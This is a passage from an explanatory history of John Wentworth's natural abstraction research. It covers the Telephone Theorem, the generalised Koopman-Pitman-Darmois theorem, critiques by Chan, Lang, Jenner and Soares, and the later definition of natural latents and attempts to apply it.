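Wentworth thought the theorem would make abstractions easier to compute for two reasons. Finding a constraint means solving equations or optimising, which can be difficult but does not require integrating over every variable in between. The functions also store the result compactly, whereas a full probability distribution over distant regions needs an exponentially large table.

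How much easier this makes the task depends on what the functions look like. The proof constructs fₙ(Mₙ) as the probability distribution over M₁ given Mₙ, which is the kind of object that took too much computation to find in the first place. Leon Lang, a researcher who later helped write a formal proof, commented in what he called an "uncharitable summary" that predicting M₁ from Mₙ only requires the distribution of M₁ given Mₙ, which is a tautology, and that this distribution eventually stops changing from layer to layer. He thought Wentworth wanted to replace the distribution with quantities like temperature or volume, but had no idea how to find them in general. The task becomes easier when a system has simple conserved quantities and somebody can find them.

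### The missing dimension

The linear experiment had measured the size of the summary. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, pointed out that the Telephone Theorem does not constrain that size. The theorem holds even for a chain in which every layer copies the previous one perfectly, where the summary is as large as the system. It also holds for both doubling maps, although all hundred starting positions survive with a hundred independent points on a hundred lines, and none survive with a hundred points on circles.

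This matters because abstractability is a claim about how small a summary can be. Wentworth had written that the claim was "basically proven" if his proofs held up, although he added in the same comment that he had not yet addressed the summary's dimension. Chan and colleagues agreed that the universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances, but objected that the theorems did not show the summaries were low-dimensional, which was the part that needed proof.

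Wentworth conceded the point, saying he had been overexcited and had made too strong a claim. For a while he had treated deterministic constraints as practically implying a low dimension, based on intuitions from physics, where a handful of conserved quantities is often enough. In hindsight he thought this was "arguably not true in general at all". The April experiment, though narrow, had therefore produced an estimate of how many numbers a summary needs, which the more general theorem could not provide.

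### The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

Wentworth's other replacement tool was the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, his April guess at why the summary stayed the same size in larger neighbourhoods. He spent a couple of months working it out. For independent samples X₁, …, Xₙ from a distribution with parameters Θ, the exponential-family form that the original theorem requires is

$$P(X\mid\Theta)=\frac{1}{Z(\Theta)}\,e^{\,f(\Theta)\cdot\sum_i g(X_i)}\prod_i h(X_i).$$

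Here Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The samples affect what one learns about Θ only through the sum of the g(Xᵢ), so this sum is the summary. For a normal distribution, g(x) is the pair (x, x²).

In the version for sparse Bayes nets in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, some variables need not have this form. If the summary has D dimensions and each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. For a circuit of simple logic gates with k = 6 and a summary of three numbers, that means fewer than 108 exceptions, even if the circuit has a million variables.

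A reader asked what "dimension" meant, since one can pack any list of real numbers into a single real number, for example by interleaving their digits. With no restriction on the functions, every summary could be one-dimensional, so counting dimensions only makes sense if the functions have to be reasonably smooth. The linear experiment avoided this problem because its summaries were weighted sums.

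Wentworth hoped to combine his two tools. Given the abstraction, the low-level variables in distant parts of the world would follow an exponential-family distribution, and the quantities in its exponent would be the deterministic constraints from the Telephone Theorem. Statistical mechanics already uses distributions of this form, usually with energy as the constraint. In September 2021 he had rough arguments for a general formula of this kind and thought he was close to a program that could compute a simulation's natural abstractions.

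The plan also required the summary to be small and the low-level variables to still form a sparse network once the abstraction is known. The generalised theorem assumes the first condition, which the Telephone Theorem does not establish. Wentworth later believed he had proved the second, but the proof was wrong. Chan and colleagues wrote out a formal proof of the generalised theorem, with some technical conditions still to clarify. Wentworth told them he had no remaining evidence for the statement he had hoped to prove about the theorem's link to abstractions, and put the chance that it was false at 80%.

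## How later progress reports and critics treated the attempt

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, covered the project in his Alignment Newsletter in April 2021. He put the summary in the linear experiment at between three and ten dimensions, depending on how one counts, and took this as support for abstractability. He thought the experiment gave little evidence about human-compatibility. Some weak versions of the natural abstraction hypothesis seemed obviously true to him. For example, one could be confident that GPT-3, a language model of the time, would respond to an unfamiliar kind of question with real words rather than random characters. Wentworth's version seemed much stronger to him, and he was excited to see how the project would turn out.

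After Wentworth dropped the linear method that September, he kept the goal of an algorithm that computes the abstractions in a simulation.

### Experiments without a write-up

In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, one of his year-end reports on his research plan, Wentworth wrote that he had hoped to have efficient algorithms for simulated environments by the middle of that year, and that this "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. He had also tried to calculate "local" abstractions in a neural network that generates images, which worked "quite well". He did not write up either experiment.

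The success was modest. In a comment on *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024), Wentworth explained that the image network was a small one trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At the time, he counted it as a success if he could move anything in the picture in any natural way. In March 2023, he had also mentioned some simple checks from the previous summer that looked for information at a distance in MNIST networks. These were probably the same work.

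Each experiment took Wentworth a few days or weeks. He said he had learned what he needed from them for the moment, so theory was the bottleneck again. He acknowledged that theory moving faster than practice could be a sign of theory losing touch with reality, but the gap was still too small to worry him much. His next step was to implement the algorithms implied by his general formula for abstractions. The proof of that formula later turned out to be wrong.

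### The review of March 2023

Chan and colleagues gave the linear approach only one sentence in their long review because it "did not pan out", as Wentworth himself had explained. They were more concerned that there had been no major tests almost two years after he announced the project, even though he regarded the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. In April, September and December 2021, he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon.

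The reviewers thought that people studying the insides of neural networks were already making progress on convergence, with mixed results. Different image networks often develop similar circuits. But Chan had worked on a study of networks trained to combine elements of mathematical groups, which found that networks with the same architecture could learn different representations even when trained on the same data in the same order.

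Wentworth replied that he ran experiments to find the right answers, not to produce an impressive, defensible proof. He believed academic incentives push researchers to make their work more defensible than the search for truth requires. He said he already had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was in a form outsiders could assess. For the details he was still working out, it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing.

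That is a reasonable way to choose experiments, but it doesn't justify leaving them unpublished. Nobody else can learn from the Game of Life failure without knowing what he and Andrade tried. The April experiment was more useful to other researchers because Wentworth published the singular values, so they could draw their own conclusions. One reviewer agreed with him about academia and admitted adding things to papers purely for defensibility, but still thought more precision would get Wentworth to true results faster.

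The reviewers also sketched an experiment, and Wentworth loved the idea. It would involve training a model to generate MNIST digits, then searching for the smallest variable that makes the pixels independent of one another once its value is known. Ideally this variable would record the digit and the handwriting style, because someone who knows both learns little about the bottom half of a six from seeing the top half. The reviewers warned that the calculation might be intractable, because the training objective would need a term for each of an image's 784 pixels.

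### Choosing the variables

Another criticism was that every definition Wentworth had proposed assumes that someone has already divided the system into variables. The reviewers gave the example of two particles on a line that are always on the same side of the origin. The position of either particle reveals which side the other is on, so the two positions share information. But an equally good description, which physicists also use, gives the centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and these two quantities may share no information.

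The April network is a more extreme example, though the reviewers did not use it. Wentworth took its variables and graph as given. One could instead describe the same network by its noise terms, each of which is a variable minus the weighted sum of its parents. This loses no information, because the noise terms determine all the original variables. However, the noise terms are independent of one another, so those in one region carry no information about those in any other, and the summary shrinks from about three numbers to none.

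Wentworth replied to the reviewers that the local, causal structure of the universe strongly favours one way of dividing it up. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix five widely separated patches of spacetime, and that a learner's senses will not normally mix them that way. Changing the description within a single patch, he said, does no harm. The linear model supports this last point, since an invertible linear change within either neighbourhood does not change the rank of the cross-covariance matrix.

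Locality alone does not rule out the noise terms, though, because each one combines a variable only with its parents, which are its immediate neighbours in the mesh. One reviewer raised a similar difficulty in reply, that many local changes to overlapping neighbourhoods can add up to a change involving many variables. Wentworth's point about the senses is a better defence, because a learner that observes the original variables would have to know the weights exactly to recover the noise terms. But that defence makes the abstractions depend on what learners can observe as well as on the physical system.

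The review also noted that the mathematics defines the relevant information as a whole, without dividing it into separate concepts. A gear's rotation speed and its temperature are both natural abstractions, but an arbitrary weighted sum of the two presumably is not. The April method has the same limitation. It can count the dimensions of a summary but can't identify three distinct concepts, because any three independent weighted sums of its three summary variables contain the same information. The SVD selects among them by size of covariance, which depends on the units.

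### Finite distances

The Telephone Theorem describes what information survives in the limit of infinite distance. Chan and colleagues objected that most useful abstractions matter only at finite distances. A gear's rotation speed is relevant to someone a few feet away, but noise makes it undetectable from another galaxy. They asked whether abstractions come in clearly separated levels or change gradually with distance.

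This objection does not apply to the April experiment, which measured finite distances in a finite network. The experiment still does not settle the question about levels. If the summary is small because of fast decay, its size of three applies only to a particular distance. Runs at a series of distances would show whether the size falls gradually or stays constant over long stretches, but Wentworth did not publish such a series.

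Wentworth fully agreed with this criticism of the theorems and said he had been working on the problem for a couple of months. He also defended giving only proof sketches partly on the grounds that he had not yet known the best way to handle finite approximations and saw little value in formalising the wrong version.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, made much the same complaint later that month in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023). He thought the technical results did not support Wentworth's claims about them, though he did not discuss the linear experiment. He shared Wentworth's hope that concepts like "window" might resemble energy in a gas, which even a superintelligence would have to use if it could not simulate every particle.

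Soares examined a theorem about redrawing a system's variables one at a time, each from its distribution given all the others. According to the theorem, once the information that never changes during this process is known, other facts about the system reveal almost nothing about variables sufficiently far along an infinite list. Soares constructed an example in which the amount of shared information in the infinite system was not the limit of the amounts in larger and larger finite ones. He concluded that the theorem did not apply to windows, since there are only finitely many of them.

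Soares also found a gap in how Wentworth used the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. The information that makes distant regions independent may be small, but there may still be no small summary of the local observations that captures everything they reveal about that information. The theorem assumes such summaries exist, and Soares thought the real task was to explain why they are so common. Wentworth admitted that he kept failing to distinguish small information from a small summary, and called it a "great big gap". The gap does not arise in a linear-Gaussian network, where the rank of the cross-covariance matrix determines the size of the local summary.

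In a reply to the review, Wentworth said that he and Soares had talked more than a year earlier, when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak. He said he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty" of extending the results to finite approximations, but doubted that this fully explained why they saw the work so differently.

### Natural latents

By the end of 2023, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell had a new definition that worked for finite systems. It concerns latent variables, which are unobserved variables used in a model to explain observations. They call a latent variable Λ natural over two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, if the parts are independent given Λ (mediation) and either part alone is enough to determine Λ (redundancy). Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. One can estimate it from any moderately large chunk of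 the gas, and distant chunks are approximately independent given the temperature.

Real systems rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so the definition allows an error in each, measured in bits:

$$I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}},\qquad H(\Lambda\mid X_i)\le\epsilon_{\text{red}}\ \text{ for } i=1,2 .$$

The first quantity is the information the parts still share once Λ is known. The second is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part. *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) lists among the main improvements that the definition tolerates approximation and needs neither an infinite system nor a graph.

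*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables, each of which satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

For the "only if" part, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because the two are independent once either is known. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. For the other direction, all the information that X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's latent, including anything that one can work out from either part alone. Small errors in the conditions lead to only a small error in the translation.

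Their one numerical example is a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The majority result is usually the same in both batches. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

This answers the objection about infinite limits and also bears on convergence. But the choice of variables remains a problem, since the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂. A natural latent may also not exist, and if one does, the theorem doesn't limit its size or show how to compute it from a simulation.

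The April network, for example, has no exact natural latent for two neighbourhoods that share information. Every variable has its own noise, so no varying quantity can be worked out with certainty from each neighbourhood separately. A constant can, but knowing it does not make the neighbourhoods independent. A summary variable is a candidate for an approximate latent if it is rounded so that estimates from the two neighbourhoods usually agree. Coarser rounding makes the estimates agree more often but leaves more of the dependence between the neighbourhoods unexplained. Wentworth and Lorell do not work through a case like this.

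### Attempts to apply the new theory

*The Plan − 2023 Version* mentions small tests in the Game of Life, an Ising model (a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours) and equations for chemicals that react as they spread, but gives no results. Wentworth and Lorell spent most of their time on theory, talking through cases such as a simulated rigid object represented as connected particles, as cells in a fixed grid, or on a mesh that changes over time. These cases are relevant to the reviewers' complaint about variables because a good theory should find the same object in every representation.

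They then spent three to four months trying to build an image editor. They planned to find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let users edit those, hoping the edits would correspond to human concepts. At every step they tried the easiest approach, expecting to learn something even if it failed. It did not work very well, and they learned little. In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth called the project a "pretty major mistake". He said in a comment that the results were about as good as those on the MNIST network, but that this time he had wanted edits as specific as moving one person's head.

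The two also worked for several weeks on fluid mechanics, which was closer to the 2021 plan. People who simulate fluids at several scales must choose which summary statistics to carry from one scale to the next, and ideally natural latents would supply these automatically. By the end of 2024 the project had produced nothing notable.

A commenter reminded Wentworth of his earlier remark about theory losing touch with reality, and thought that further theoretical results would be little progress if the hard part was getting good results on neural networks. Wentworth said he worried more about the opposite mistake of relying on findings about today's networks that might not apply to future ones.

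One of the 2023 review's three authors, probably Jenner, later stood by its criticisms but regretted not making clearer how much more optimistic Wentworth's writing was than the reviewer's own view. To this reviewer, natural abstractions now seemed to attract less discussion, perhaps because Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentoring in a training programme for new researchers, and because other approaches to AI safety had drawn people away. Some people might also have quietly become more pessimistic.

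In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth described natural latents as a major foothold and said his main focus had moved to finding the next foothold. He reported no new simulations. The problems he listed included how to represent the information in a natural latent, how to find the laws that relate high-level variables to one another, and how to generate a realistic low-level state that matches a given summary. The last problem is a routine calculation in a linear-Gaussian network, where the low-level variables still have a Gaussian distribution once the summary is known.

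Several commenters doubted that Wentworth was close to a general theory. One thought he had generalized from too few examples and had lumped together different things, such as a particular tree and the category of trees. Another described the work as understanding "some extremely toy cases a bit better" and estimated that 10,000 people in history had contributed at least as much to the understanding of concepts, but could be persuaded that it was nearer 1,000. The first commenter strongly disagreed with that comparison and ranked Wentworth third among all writers on the philosophy of alignment.

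Wentworth had also asked why technical diagrams, from electronic circuits to software dependencies, so often consist of a few parts joined by lines. A commenter suggested that people draw such diagrams because they cannot keep track of many interactions at once, and leave out whatever does not fit. No textbook intuitively explains why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because a diagram of the reasons would have too many arrows for anyone to follow. If this is right, the small summaries in science and engineering are weaker evidence for abstractability than they seem, since people may have selected the cases where a small summary works.
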